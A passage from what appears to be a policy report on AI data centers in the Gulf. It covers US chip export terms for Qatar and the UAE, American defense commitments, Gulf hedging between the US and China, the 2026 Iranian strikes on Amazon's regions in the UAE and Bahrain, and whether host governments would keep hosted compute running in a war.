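Two thirds of the chips are for American-operated sites, where Washington should be able to stop them faster than at sites run by QAI. Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026), a Dow Jones report, describes these as data centers "owned" by American companies, but the Commerce Department says "operated", which could include an American company running Qatari-owned chips in a Qatari-owned building.

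The Qatar deal includes security requirements on physical access, remote access and "Know Your Customer" checks, which oblige an operator to find out who is really renting its chips. BIS will monitor compliance. The department calls these requirements "rigorous" but has published only their headings. Readers of the announcement can't tell, for example, whether Qatar must allow surprise inspections or whether QAI must tell BIS when it takes on a large customer.

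The schedule gives the United States some leverage over Qatar. Spread evenly over the 25 months to the end of 2028, 300,000 chips is 12,000 a month. If BIS found a serious violation after a year, it could refuse to license the roughly 156,000 chips still undelivered. By the autumn of 2028, it could withhold only the last few shipments, which would give it little leverage unless Qatar wanted another deal. The leverage over G42 depends on a single decision in April 2027, when BIS can decide whether G42 keeps its exemption. Until then, G42 can take delivery of as many chips as it can buy.

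### American promises to defend the hosts

The published American defense promise to Qatar is much stronger than anything public for the UAE, although the UAE has better access to chips. The United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a status it shares only with India. Al Otaiba (2026), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*, presented it as a sign of deep trust. The status covers areas such as joint exercises, defense trade and making the two militaries' systems work together, but it includes no public commitment to fight for the UAE. The two countries also signed a defense cooperation agreement in 2017, but its text is not public.

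Qatar got its defense promise after Israel bombed a meeting of Hamas leaders in Doha in September 2025. Three weeks later, President Trump signed an executive order, *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar*. Under the order, the United States will treat any armed attack on Qatar's "territory, sovereignty, or critical infrastructure" as a threat to U.S. peace and security and respond with "all lawful and appropriate measures", including military ones if necessary. The order also requires the Pentagon to maintain joint plans with Qatar for a rapid response.

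This wording lets the president decide what response is necessary, but NATO's treaty gives each ally similar discretion. The order's legal form is a larger weakness. *Why Trump’s Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Senate never ratified the order and that the next president could easily reverse it. The order also creates no legally enforceable rights, so neither Qatar nor a company with a wrecked data center could sue over a broken promise. Even so, CSIS considers the order unprecedented for an Arab country.

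Saudi Arabia's position is harder to judge because the governments appear not to have released the Strategic Defense Agreement that President Trump and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman signed in November 2025. According to The Soufan Center (2025), a security research group, Trump indicated that the agreement committed the United States to defending the Kingdom, and the crown prince had wanted a pact like Qatar's. But the White House's summary does not include a promise to respond to an attack. It says the agreement strengthens deterrence, makes it easier for American defense companies to work in the Kingdom and gets Saudi Arabia to pay some American costs.

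Analysts at the Middle East Institute, another Washington think tank, did not know whether the agreement contained language like Qatar's. They noted that Saudis remember that the first Trump administration did nothing after Iran attacked their oil facilities in September 2019. Saudi Arabia also became a major non-NATO ally, but Al Majalla's *No US-Saudi defence treaty yet, but a good first step* points out that this status carries no duty of mutual defense and that the United States can revoke it at any time.

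The published deals do not exchange AI hosting for American defense, though some Gulf watchers have suspected that the point of hosting is to give Washington a reason to defend the region even after it stops needing the oil. The closest link is the timing of Qatar's deal. On the day the Commerce Department announced the chips, Secretary of State Marco Rubio met Qatar's prime minister in Washington and reaffirmed the American commitment to Qatar's security. They also discussed better air and missile defenses for Qatar's territory and critical infrastructure, according to Gulf Times' *A partnership scales new heights* (2026). Both governments may well see chips and defense as parts of one relationship, but the Commerce Department did not make either promise depend on the other.

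### Attack, diversion and seizure

None of the published texts for the three countries covers what happens to a data center if the host seizes it, or who may use it during a war. Qatar has the most detailed public promises of both kinds, so a hypothetical cluster there shows how much they cover. Suppose an American cloud company operates 50,000 chips near Doha for an American AI developer, in a building owned by a Qatari company.

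If an Iranian missile hits a data center in Qatar, the executive order applies because the building is on Qatari territory, even though the order does not name data centers or define "critical infrastructure". The president must then decide how to respond, and could send ships, impose sanctions or issue a statement. The order does not promise to defend the site or replace the chips, and the developer may still be offline months later. The term "critical infrastructure" might matter more if someone cut an undersea cable outside Qatari waters or attacked the cluster with malware, though it might be disputed whether either was an "armed attack".

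If a Chinese company rents the chips through a front company in Singapore, the relevant promise is the know-your-customer requirement. BIS could investigate, demand that the operator cut off the customer, and hold back the next shipment. Security conditions handle this kind of problem best because the operator is American, wants more chips, and can end the customer's access from its own offices.

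If the Qatari government takes over the building, neither the security conditions nor the defense promise helps much. The order covers external attacks on Qatar, not a takeover by its own government. Sending soldiers into the data hall might violate the conditions on physical access, but outsiders don't know whether those conditions bind the Qatari state or only the companies. The obvious American response would be to lock the accounts and stop exporting chips, which Washington could do without any agreement.

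A shortage of electricity would be less dramatic and perhaps more likely. If a war damaged Qatar's power plants and the government had to choose between homes, hospitals and the cluster, it would almost certainly turn off the cluster, and most people would think that was right. No published term guarantees the developer a minimum supply of power, advance warning or time to copy its work out of the country. No published term stops Washington from ordering the American operator to shut down or leave, even if Qatar has kept all its promises.

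## Gulf states between Washington and Beijing

Saudi Arabia's state oil company runs Chinese AI models, and the country's phone network uses Huawei equipment. But its state-backed AI company, Humain, buys Nvidia chips and promises never to buy from Huawei. The UAE's record is just as mixed. Which side these governments would take in a crisis between Washington and Beijing matters to who leads in AI, because they could take compute away from American developers and could also supply it to Chinese ones.

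### Hedging, neutrality and alignment

Hedging means keeping useful ties with two rival powers to avoid depending wholly on either. Kuik, in *Hedging as a Policy Without Pronouncement*, compares it to insurance, which governments want when the stakes are high and they can't predict how the rivalry will turn out. He adds that governments almost never admit to hedging, because doing so would signal distrust. Outsiders have to infer it from a government's actions, and several other policies can look similar.

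| Policy | Meaning | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Keeping ties with both powers as insurance | Accepting a cost or a penalty to keep the second tie |
| Neutrality | Taking neither side in a conflict | Refusing bases and wartime help to both powers |
| Alignment | Siding with one power, by treaty or in practice | Hosting its troops and dropping its rival's suppliers at its request |
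| Commercial diversification | Buying from several suppliers for price or quality | Switching to the best offer, whatever the supplier's nationality |

Scholars disagree about how much "hedging" should cover. *Better safe than sorry* (Simón and Figiaconi, 2024) limits it to security and requires a state to keep roughly equal military ties with both powers, or none with either. By that definition, the UAE would count as informally aligned with the United States, because it hosts an American air force unit at Al Dhafra, south of Abu Dhabi, and has no known Chinese equivalent today. Kuik's definition also covers trade and technology, and he lists the UAE and Qatar among the hedgers. *The art of hedging* (Bakir and Al-Shamari, 2025), which involved consulting officials and experts in the Gulf, the United States and China, applies the term to Saudi Arabia too.

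The broader definition is more useful for data centers, because a government can rely on American air defenses and Chinese phone masts at the same time.

### G42 and Huawei

G42's ties to China predate the company. Pegasus, a firm linked to G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, opened a Beijing subsidiary in 2015 and signed an agreement with Huawei in 2017, according to The Wire China. G42 later built data centers with Huawei equipment.

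In November 2023 The New York Times reported that American officials had warned the UAE about G42's Chinese connections. Within weeks G42 announced it would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao told the Financial Times (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Microsoft's investment in April 2024 bound G42 to remove Chinese equipment. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser under President Biden, defended the investment because it had pushed Huawei out, according to Fortune (2024).

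This alignment in AI hardware was expensive because G42 had to replace equipment it already owned. The company's financial withdrawal from China was less convincing. G42's investment arm had held about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to Mattone's *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (2026). Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) reports that the holding moved to Lunate, an investment company under Sheikh Tahnoun, who also chairs G42. G42 no longer held the shares, but the same man still oversaw them. ByteDance also develops AI models, so it is the kind of customer that American officials fear might rent Emirati chips.

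The most serious allegation is that technology from G42 helped China extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported American intelligence from 2022 suggesting that G42 had given the technology to Huawei, which passed it to the Chinese military. G42 called the allegation false and defamatory. Even FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), which recommends that Washington consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE, describes the report as unconfirmed.

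If the intelligence is right, G42 helped a Chinese company at the expense of the United States, which protects the UAE. But the reported transfer took place before G42 broke with its Chinese suppliers, so it can't show that the break was false. The CIA's relationship with G42 has also changed. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, which cites The Wall Street Journal, an operative who had investigated the company's Chinese links later helped Abu Dhabi meet American security demands.

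G42 still uses Chinese software. It worked with an Abu Dhabi university and the American chip company Cerebras to launch K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This didn't break the 2023 promise, which covered hardware suppliers. It is also weak evidence that G42 is hedging between Washington and Beijing, since Qwen is good and free to download, and a company with no interest in diplomacy might have chosen it too.

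### The base and the port

The UAE's military ties with China are harder to explain as ordinary business. Around 2020, after the UAE refused Americans access to part of Zayed Military City in Abu Dhabi, American officials concluded that Chinese soldiers were staying at the base, according to Middle East Eye's *US intelligence assessed Chinese military was hosted at base in UAE*. The claim comes from two unnamed former officials, who would not say how the United States knew or what the soldiers were doing.

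According to Middle East Eye, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that a Chinese military port was under construction near Abu Dhabi, and in a second article that the UAE had stopped the project at Washington's request. Leaked US documents indicated that construction had resumed about a year later. If so, the UAE made a concession under pressure and then quietly reversed it. That is a reason to check its promises about chips, though it doesn't prove the UAE would break them, since a supply of Nvidia chips is much more valuable to it than an idle building site.

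The UAE has other, public ties to China. The two countries' air forces trained together in Xinjiang in 2024, and Phenomenal World says the UAE still works with China on 5G, drones and military technology. The United States had promised the UAE F-35 fighter jets in return for normal relations with Israel, but the sale stalled under President Biden, partly over the UAE's ties to China. Keeping those ties at the risk of losing the jets looks like genuine hedging.

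### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has kept more of its Chinese technology than the UAE, and Washington has allowed this. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have built data centers in the region, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). Huawei also supplies the 5G network of STC, the Saudi phone company, although American officials have objected since 2019. Aramco has installed models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in its data centers in Dammam. Alat, a company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, has a $2 billion joint venture with the Chinese computer maker Lenovo to build servers.

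Humain has gone furthest to satisfy Washington. In October 2025 its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company had given American officials detailed guarantees, including a promise not to buy Huawei equipment. "I will never do that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). Three weeks later, the Commerce Department approved Humain's first large order of chips.

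The undertaking covers only one buyer and one supplier, so it doesn't stop STC from buying Huawei equipment or Aramco from running DeepSeek. Humain's restraint also results partly from American law. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls, according to Fortune (2025). A Saudi company that wanted Nvidia chips would therefore have avoided Ascend chips even if it had no loyalty to the United States.

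*The Gulf sovereignty paradox* raises the question of whether Washington is unwilling to press Riyadh as hard as it pressed Abu Dhabi, or whether the Saudi relationship is too large. Replacing a national phone network would also cost far more than replacing the equipment in one company's data centers.

### Gulf money in France

France gives the Gulf states a third option. The UAE has committed between $35 billion and $59 billion to French data centers, and even the lower figure is more than the reported cost of Stargate UAE. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, has put money into the French AI developer Mistral and into a Paris data center built around it. Aramco has invested in Pasqal, a French quantum computing company. Just Security's analysts read the MGX and Aramco investments as a sign of interest in keeping options outside both the American and Chinese systems.

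These investments reduce Gulf dependence on American developers and cloud companies much more than dependence on American chips, which large French clusters will probably use too. The UAE would also give up physical control of its compute in Paris, because the French government would be the host and could seize it from its Emirati owners.

### Chips as an anchor

The argument for selling chips to the Gulf is that the sales tie its governments to Washington. Soliman (2026) makes this case most fully in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, a report for the Middle East Institute. A Gulf data center that uses American chips and cloud software and follows American security rules will need American suppliers for years. It will also spread American technical standards to customers in the Middle East, South Asia and Africa, where Chinese companies would otherwise sell their own systems. Gulf money also helps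 pay for AI infrastructure in the United States.

According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, one aim of the 2025 deals was to keep Gulf infrastructure on American rather than Chinese technology. If Washington turns willing partners away, it risks China quickly filling the gap, according to Middle East Institute commentary. RUSI's *Silicon Sandstorms* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called fears of indirect Chinese access naive, though he has an obvious interest in the matter.

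Critics reply that the dependence is mutual and that the host gains leverage as the chips arrive. Before President Trump's second term, the semiconductor researcher Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that a Gulf host could give Chinese customers cloud access, or train models itself and send them to China, neither of which would require smuggling chips. Pilz also thought that moving compute abroad would weaken American influence over whether people used it responsibly. Yusuf Mahmood of the research organization RAND expected model weights to be much harder to protect there.

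Just Security's analysts similarly argued against the July 2026 rule that let approved Emirati buyers import chips without licenses, saying it would increase the UAE's influence over American AI policy and give away control over compute, one of Washington's most valuable assets. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* adds an accusation of corruption, listing ten decisions favorable to the UAE made after people linked to Sheikh Tahnoun invested in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company.

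The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Transformer's article acknowledges that blocking all exports could push Arab governments toward China, and suggests selling chips with conditions. Soliman says the deals help the United States if they are "done right", with Washington shaping the rules. New Lines Institute's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* treats G42's break with Chinese hardware as proof that the UAE can accommodate American concerns, and proposes adjusting future shipments according to how many chips go missing. All three assume that Washington will keep checking, so the argument for chips as an anchor is weaker for a buyer that no longer needs a license.

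### The record since May 2025

Washington has won its clearest concessions while still holding chips back. Humain gave its guarantees about Huawei while its license was pending, and G42 dropped its Chinese suppliers before Microsoft invested. The July 2026 exemption, by contrast, brought no visible Emirati concession on China. Gulf states seem more willing to change their behavior while they are waiting for chips than after they have them.

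Despite more than a year of slow American licensing, neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia appears to have turned to Huawei for a large AI cluster. Both kept waiting for Nvidia chips, and the UAE invested some of its money in France. So far, this is evidence against the warning that China would supply the Gulf if the United States did not. It also suggests that Washington could have asked for more without losing either customer, at least while American chips were clearly better.

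The supply of American chips has done little to remove Chinese technology that doesn't compete with them. Huawei equipment is still in the Saudi phone network, and Chinese models run on Gulf computers. The models are a limited problem for control of compute, because running a downloaded copy of Qwen or DeepSeek on Nvidia chips in Dammam doesn't give China any use of those chips. But it makes Saudi agencies and companies less dependent on OpenAI, so an American threat to cut off access to models would have less effect.

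The critics are right that the UAE's bargaining position improved. In under eight months, the country went from a license with secret conditions for 35,000 chips to license-free purchases for approved buyers. But hosting can't have been the main reason, because Stargate UAE had not opened. The Emirati government had other things to offer, including investment in the United States and support in the war with Iran. The Senate Democrats' list shows that favorable decisions followed the cryptocurrency investment, but not that the investment caused them.

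Simón and Figiaconi offer another explanation. They argue that great powers usually accommodate a hedging state that could tip the balance in a war, because pressure might drive it to the other side. Their examples are the Netherlands before 1914 and Singapore today. The July rule fits their theory, but Washington's hard push over the port and G42's suppliers doesn't. The UAE gave way in both cases, at least for a time.

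There appears to be no public evidence that G42 or Humain has rented advanced American chips to a Chinese company since May 2025. This is mildly reassuring at best, because few chips had arrived by the summer of 2026 and neither company publishes a list of its customers. Washington still guards against such rentals with a BIS rule in force since November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's analysis, exporters need a license to send advanced chips to data centers that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power.

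### Three kinds of host

A hedging government could do very different things with a cluster in a crisis between the United States and China.

The UAE could provide China with compute without seizing Stargate UAE. OpenAI and Oracle would presumably notice a Chinese customer on machines they operated, so the UAE would do better to use chips at a site run by G42 or an Emirati government agency. The benefit to a Chinese developer would depend heavily on how much compute it already had. Suppose it has 500,000 H100-equivalents and its compute triples every year. Renting another 200,000, a tenth of Stargate UAE's planned capacity, would bring it to 700,000 almost four months sooner than its own growth would. If it started with 2 million, the same rental would put it only about a month ahead. By comparison, OpenAI would fall back about three weeks if the UAE shut it out of the whole finished cluster.

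A host could instead stay neutral. In a war over Taiwan, for example, the Emirati government might let OpenAI keep serving customers and doing research in Abu Dhabi but forbid any work for the American military. OpenAI could do the military work at home, so its lead would hardly change. Under a stricter neutrality, the UAE would stop all AI research for either side, and OpenAI would lose the use of the cluster. The UAE would also have to decide what to do about the American aircraft at Al Dhafra. Beijing could apply pressure too, and ORF Middle East asks whether the Gulf can still be truly neutral now that China has tightened export controls on critical minerals.

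Or a host could support Washington but expect something in return each time. This fits the Emirati record best. The UAE made peace with Israel and expected F-35s, and G42 gave up Huawei and got Microsoft's investment and access to Nvidia chips. Humain's guarantees suggest that Saudi Arabia bargains in a similar way, although it has given up less. Eleonora Ardemagni, an analyst at the Italian institute ISPI, argues in Alhurra's *Why the Gulf Is Getting Friendly with China* that Saudi Arabia's ties with other powers reinforce American security guarantees rather than replace them.

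The evidence that Gulf states would hand compute to China is much weaker. It consists mainly of disputed intelligence about G42's conduct before 2023 and of military ties that have little to do with data centers. Whether they would stay neutral is almost untested, because no American-Chinese crisis since the deals has forced a Gulf government to choose. A government that has bargained with Washington in peacetime might still decide that a war between the United States, its protector, and China, one of its largest trading partners, was too dangerous to join, whatever it was offered.

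Competition between the UAE and Saudi Arabia limits what either can demand from developers. The two countries are building rival data centers instead of bargaining together, as *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* points out, so a developer that finds Abu Dhabi too demanding can talk to Riyadh about its next site. That option helps little once a crisis has begun. If the UAE delayed a decision about Stargate UAE for a month while it negotiated with Washington, OpenAI could lose a month of work there even if the UAE had always intended to side with the United States.

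## Whether hosted compute stays available in a war

Crisis reliability is the likelihood that a developer can keep using hosted compute during a war or a political rupture. It depends on whether the host is willing to let the developer use the site, whether the host and the operator can keep it running, and whether an enemy can destroy it.

The developer keeps access to a cluster only if it passes all three tests. If the cluster had an 80% chance of passing each one, and the tests were independent, the chance of keeping access would be only about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). In practice the tests are not independent. A host that sides openly with Washington is probably more willing to keep an American cluster running, but its support also gives Washington's enemies a reason to bomb the cluster.

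The 2026 Iran war was the first large test of whether hosted compute stays available in a war. It began on February 28 with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, and the two sides reached a deal in June, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says deal to end Mideast war 'declaration of US defeat'* (2026). By late July the ceasefire had collapsed. ABC News' *Iran says war with US remains volatile* (2026) reported that leaders meeting in Qatar on December 5 still worried that the war had no clear exit.

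### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Amazon's cloud company, AWS, divides its data centers into regions and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, far enough from the next zone that a single fire or flood should not stop both. AWS had one region in the UAE and one in Bahrain, each with three zones.

At about 4:30 p.m. UAE time on March 1, "objects" hit a data center in one of Amazon's Emirati zones and started a fire. The fire department shut off the power, including the generators, and Amazon had to wait for permission to turn it back on, according to a company notice quoted by 404 Media. A zone in Bahrain lost power the next morning. Amazon first expected the repair there to take "many hours" and then "at least a day".

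By the early hours of March 3, Amazon had attributed the damage to drones. Its notices, preserved in outage tracker Pingoru's log *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), describe direct hits on two sites in the UAE and a strike near one in Bahrain. The attacks damaged the buildings and interrupted power, and water from fire suppression caused further damage. Amazon urged customers to move their work to other parts of the world.

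A second zone in Bahrain failed around March 23, according to an outage notice collected by IsDown (2026). MongoDB, which runs its customers' databases on AWS, logged the disruption publicly in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). It reported on March 26 that databases in Bahrain might not work normally, and on April 1 that they were not working at all.

Iran also struck an AWS facility in Bahrain on April 1. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's site without naming the company, but a person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the site was Amazon's, according to *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026). The region had already been failing for a week, so it is hard to tell how much of the final collapse this strike caused.

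In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had "attacked and destroyed" Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain with missiles. Amazon's public dashboard showed no confirmation of the attack, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026), though Just Security's analysts treat the hit as fact. By then, Amazon's Bahrain cloud region had been down for more than three months, so the missiles could have interrupted little work.

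On September 15, six and a half months after the first strike, Amazon gave up on part of what it had lost.

| Zone | March 3 | September 15 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, zone 1 | Working normally | Affected, recovery under way |
| UAE, zone 2 | Badly impaired | Cannot be restored |
| UAE, zone 3 | Badly impaired | Affected, recovery under way |
| Bahrain, first zone hit | No power | Cannot be restored |
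| Bahrain, other two zones | Working | Cannot be restored |

Amazon said it had "exhausted every option" for recovering Bahrain data that customers had not already moved, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). In its notice on the UAE, reproduced in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*, Amazon promised replacement equipment and an update "in the coming months".

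Availability zones failed as a protection because their designers planned for accidents. If each of three zones had a 1% chance of burning down in a given year, the chance of losing all three to separate accidents that year would be one in a million. But an enemy can deliberately target every zone in a region. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reported that Amazon acknowledged the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what its services were designed to withstand.

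Most customers in the UAE region recovered by restoring backups or copying their data elsewhere. The damaged sites were ordinary cloud data centers, whose customers mainly needed their data and a modest number of servers. But an AI developer that lost a gigawatt of chips would have nowhere to run its largest jobs, even with good backups.

### Iran's reasons

The Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon in March because it supported the American military, according to *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). They gave a similar reason for the April strike, saying they were targeting data centers that served "the enemy's" military and intelligence operations, according to *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (News On AIR, 2026). The US military buys cloud services from Amazon, but it is not publicly known whether it used these buildings.

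In July the Guards gave a different reason, describing the attack on Bahrain as retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, in southwestern Iran. The data center was now a target because it was American and within range.

Restricting what a cluster does would not protect it from an enemy that wants to destroy something valuable in retaliation for a strike elsewhere. Even if a developer banned military work at a cluster in Abu Dhabi, and inspections convinced Iran that the ban was being followed, Iran could still attack the cluster because of its value.

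Iran has already threatened Stargate UAE. It named 18 technology companies as "legitimate targets", among them G42, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, which are partners in the project. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location had not been public, but two people confirmed to Reuters that the data center is being built near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been a target. Iran does not appear to have hit the data center.

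### Keeping a site running

A data center can survive missile attacks and still stop working. The first Emirati zone went offline on March 1 partly because local firefighters turned off the electricity, which was surely the right decision. Amazon's repairs in Bahrain then depended on coordinating with local authorities and keeping its staff safe.

The third Emirati zone is more worrying. It was working normally on March 3, apart from services that relied on the other two zones. On April 30 Amazon warned that the whole UAE region could not reliably support customers' applications, and by September it listed this zone among those it was trying to recover. The cause is unclear from the notices. It could have been later damage, dependence on the broken zones, or a decision to stop relying on a site in a war zone.

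A war could also cut off staff and supplies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report in their Carnegie paper that some developers in the Middle East changed their rules on in-person work because of the danger, and that the war disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah. Spare parts for a cluster would have to arrive through such ports or by air. Foreign engineers can leave when fighting starts. Just Security's analysts cite an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI talent studied in the country, compared with nearly 70% in the United States and over 90% in Israel.

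Amazon called the first power failures "localized", so this episode offers little evidence about the effects of a national grid failure. A cluster the size of Stargate UAE would be much more vulnerable to such a failure than a cloud zone, because backup generators at the largest AI sites often cannot carry the full load.

### The revised campus

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans for the 5-gigawatt campus soon after the first attacks. The original design put everything on one 10-square-mile site. Six people familiar with the matter described the changes to Reuters, whose September report appeared in The Straits Times. Some of the later data centers, which will probably be spread around the country, may go underground. Facilities with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains, which the UAE has in its north and northeast. The new designs also include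 missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

G42 replied that work on the campus was "progressing as planned" and that the details were under continuous review. The two accounts don't really conflict. The first phase is going ahead near Al Dhafra with some added protection, and the larger changes affect buildings where construction hasn't started. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan or what the changes would cost.

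Splitting the campus into five separate one-gigawatt sites would limit the damage from missiles, since destroying one site would remove only a fifth of the capacity. However, training runs too large for one site would have to work over long-distance links.

Building a data center underground would give it only limited protection. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, so a gigawatt of chips inside a mountain would still need equipment to remove close to a gigawatt of heat, and much of that equipment would be outdoors. The power lines and transformers would also be exposed. Brookings warns that even expensive defenses may not reliably stop a long campaign of cheap drones or protect the surrounding power system.

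The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE do not appear to be running yet, since Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction in late November. In July, analysts at Just Security thought satellite images showed construction continuing despite the fighting. So the war has tested cloud data centers and an AI site under construction, but no large working AI cluster.

### What the war does to the business case

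Carnegie used a financial model to estimate the cost of the war. The model estimates the lifetime value of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data center, and in peacetime it put the UAE slightly ahead of the United States. Carnegie ran two war scenarios for the UAE.

| | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Construction delay | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | 10% | 20% |
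| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital spending | 0.5% | 1% |
| Returns compared with the United States | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

These are small losses, and the researchers concluded that a short war would do only limited damage to the UAE's appeal. They published in June, before the ceasefire collapsed. With the war unresolved in December, the prolonged-war scenario seems closer to what has happened with insurance and costs, although Stargate UAE seems to have had little delay.

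The insurance figures look low. The same paper cites an estimate that war cover in the Gulf rose nineteenfold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. If that is a yearly price, it is 5% of the insured value. At that rate, a premium of 0.5% of capital spending would insure a tenth of the site, and 1% would insure a fifth. Full cover for Stargate UAE, at the reported cost of $30 billion, would be $1.5 billion a year, and insurers might not sell that much, since they were reducing the amounts they offered. Prices should fall if the fighting stops, so it would be wrong to assume this rate for the whole life of a data center.

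Neither scenario includes a missile hitting the finished building. The model treats war as a source of delay and expense, which is a reasonable way to compare returns for a well-insured investor. It is little help in judging how reliable the compute would be in a crisis.

The Gulf's cheap electricity and enormous capital are reasons to build data centers there, but they would not keep a cluster online during an attack. Some analysts remain optimistic about the region, including Alexander (2026), who cites both advantages in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, along with governments that can decide quickly. He finished the first draft days before the war and largely kept his conclusion afterward. He may well be right that the data centers will get built.

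### Bases as a test of willingness

Neither the UAE nor Bahrain is known to have ordered Amazon to stop serving its customers during the war. This is weak evidence that either government is willing to keep hosted compute available, because neither had an obvious reason to cut it off. Iran was attacking them too, and the sites served local banks and businesses.

American military bases are a better test. In 2026, governments hosting American forces had to decide whether those forces could use their territory for a war the governments had not chosen, and their decisions varied widely.

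Spain's government refused to let the United States use the southern Spanish bases at Rota and Morón for attacks on Iran, and American refueling planes left the bases. On March 3 President Trump threatened to cut off all trade with Spain. Spain still refused, and at the end of the month it also closed its airspace to American planes involved in the war.

Britain allowed some uses of its bases and refused others. It stayed out of the opening strikes and did not let American forces launch them from British bases. On March 1, after Iran had begun firing at countries across the region, Prime Minister Keir Starmer agreed to let the United States use the bases to destroy Iranian missiles in their depots and launchers. He called this a "specific and limited defensive purpose". Trump complained publicly that Starmer had taken too long.

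The Gulf states' position was at first closer to Spain's. In January the UAE and Saudi Arabia both said they would not let anyone use their territory or airspace to attack Iran. Iran fired at its neighbors anyway, and the UAE moved toward Washington. By July, the US Commerce Department was citing the UAE's "key role" in the American campaign when it exempted the country's main buyers from chip licensing. It is unclear from that phrase what American planes were allowed to do from Emirati soil. Still, Washington gave the UAE better access to chips after it helped, whereas it threatened Spain's trade when Spain refused.

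Two lessons probably carry over to compute. An alliance does not determine a host's answer in advance, since Spain and Britain are both in NATO and responded differently. A host's answer can also change within days once missiles start landing, and Britain's and the UAE's both changed in Washington's favor.

A host country can disrupt a foreign military base without formally closing it. After a failed coup in July 2016, the Turkish authorities cut outside power to Incirlik, an air base from which American planes were bombing the Islamic State. The base ran on generators for about a week. A gigawatt cluster that lost outside power would probably have to shut down most of its chips.

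Military use is easier for outsiders to see at a base than at a compute cluster. People near Rota know when a loaded tanker takes off, so the Spanish government could not quietly permit the flights and deny them to its voters. From the outside, a cluster helping American officers choose targets looks the same as one doing civilian work. A nervous host government could therefore leave it running and claim not to know what it does, which should make permission easier to give.

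But the same invisibility makes a limited permission like Britain's hard to enforce. The British government could tell roughly where a bomber was going, but an Emirati official who wanted to allow only "defensive" inference would have to trust OpenAI's word or demand access to its logs, which OpenAI would be reluctant to give. An official who trusted nobody could, in practice, only leave the whole cluster on or turn it off.

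A host's refusal would also do more harm with data centers than with air bases, because American planes could leave Spain and operate from elsewhere, while the chips in Abu Dhabi would have to stay.

### An ultimatum to the host

The war showed that a state with drones and missiles can disable data centers in a neighboring country for more than half a year, even if some of the drones miss. American promises to defend the Gulf did not prevent this, and Brookings points out that no agreement with a host can guarantee a site's physical safety.

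There is little evidence on whether operators can keep a site running in a war, and what exists is discouraging. Amazon is one of the most experienced operators in the world, yet even the Emirati zone that was still working normally on March 3 later had problems, which the company has not explained. A newer and much larger cluster might do better if it is protected by interceptors and concrete, or worse because one broken part can interrupt a training run.

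It is still unclear whether Gulf governments would be willing to keep an American developer's compute running at the expense of their own safety, because none had to make that choice. A future war could easily force it. Suppose Iran told the UAE that it would spare the country's power and desalination plants if Stargate UAE shut down, and would destroy them if it did not. The Emirati government would have to weigh drinking water for millions of people against setting OpenAI back by perhaps three weeks. Even if it had excellent relations with Washington and fully intended to honor its contracts, it would have a strong reason to turn the cluster off.

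## Emergency powers of allied states over data centers

The Emirati government could shut down Stargate UAE, and its own courts would be unlikely to stop it. A British or Norwegian minister would need a law that allowed them to shut down an American cluster in their country, because the operator could ask a judge to cancel the order.

An emergency power lets a government direct, run or take property without the owner's consent. Ordinary regulation sets rules in advance for every company of a certain kind, such as a duty to report cyberattacks, while foreign investment approval decides who may buy or build something. If an American company wanted to build a cluster in the north of England, the government could refuse the investment. If the cluster were built, a regulator could fine the company for poor security. But only an emergency power would let a minister order the site to stop a particular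 job immediately, or send in officials to run the site.

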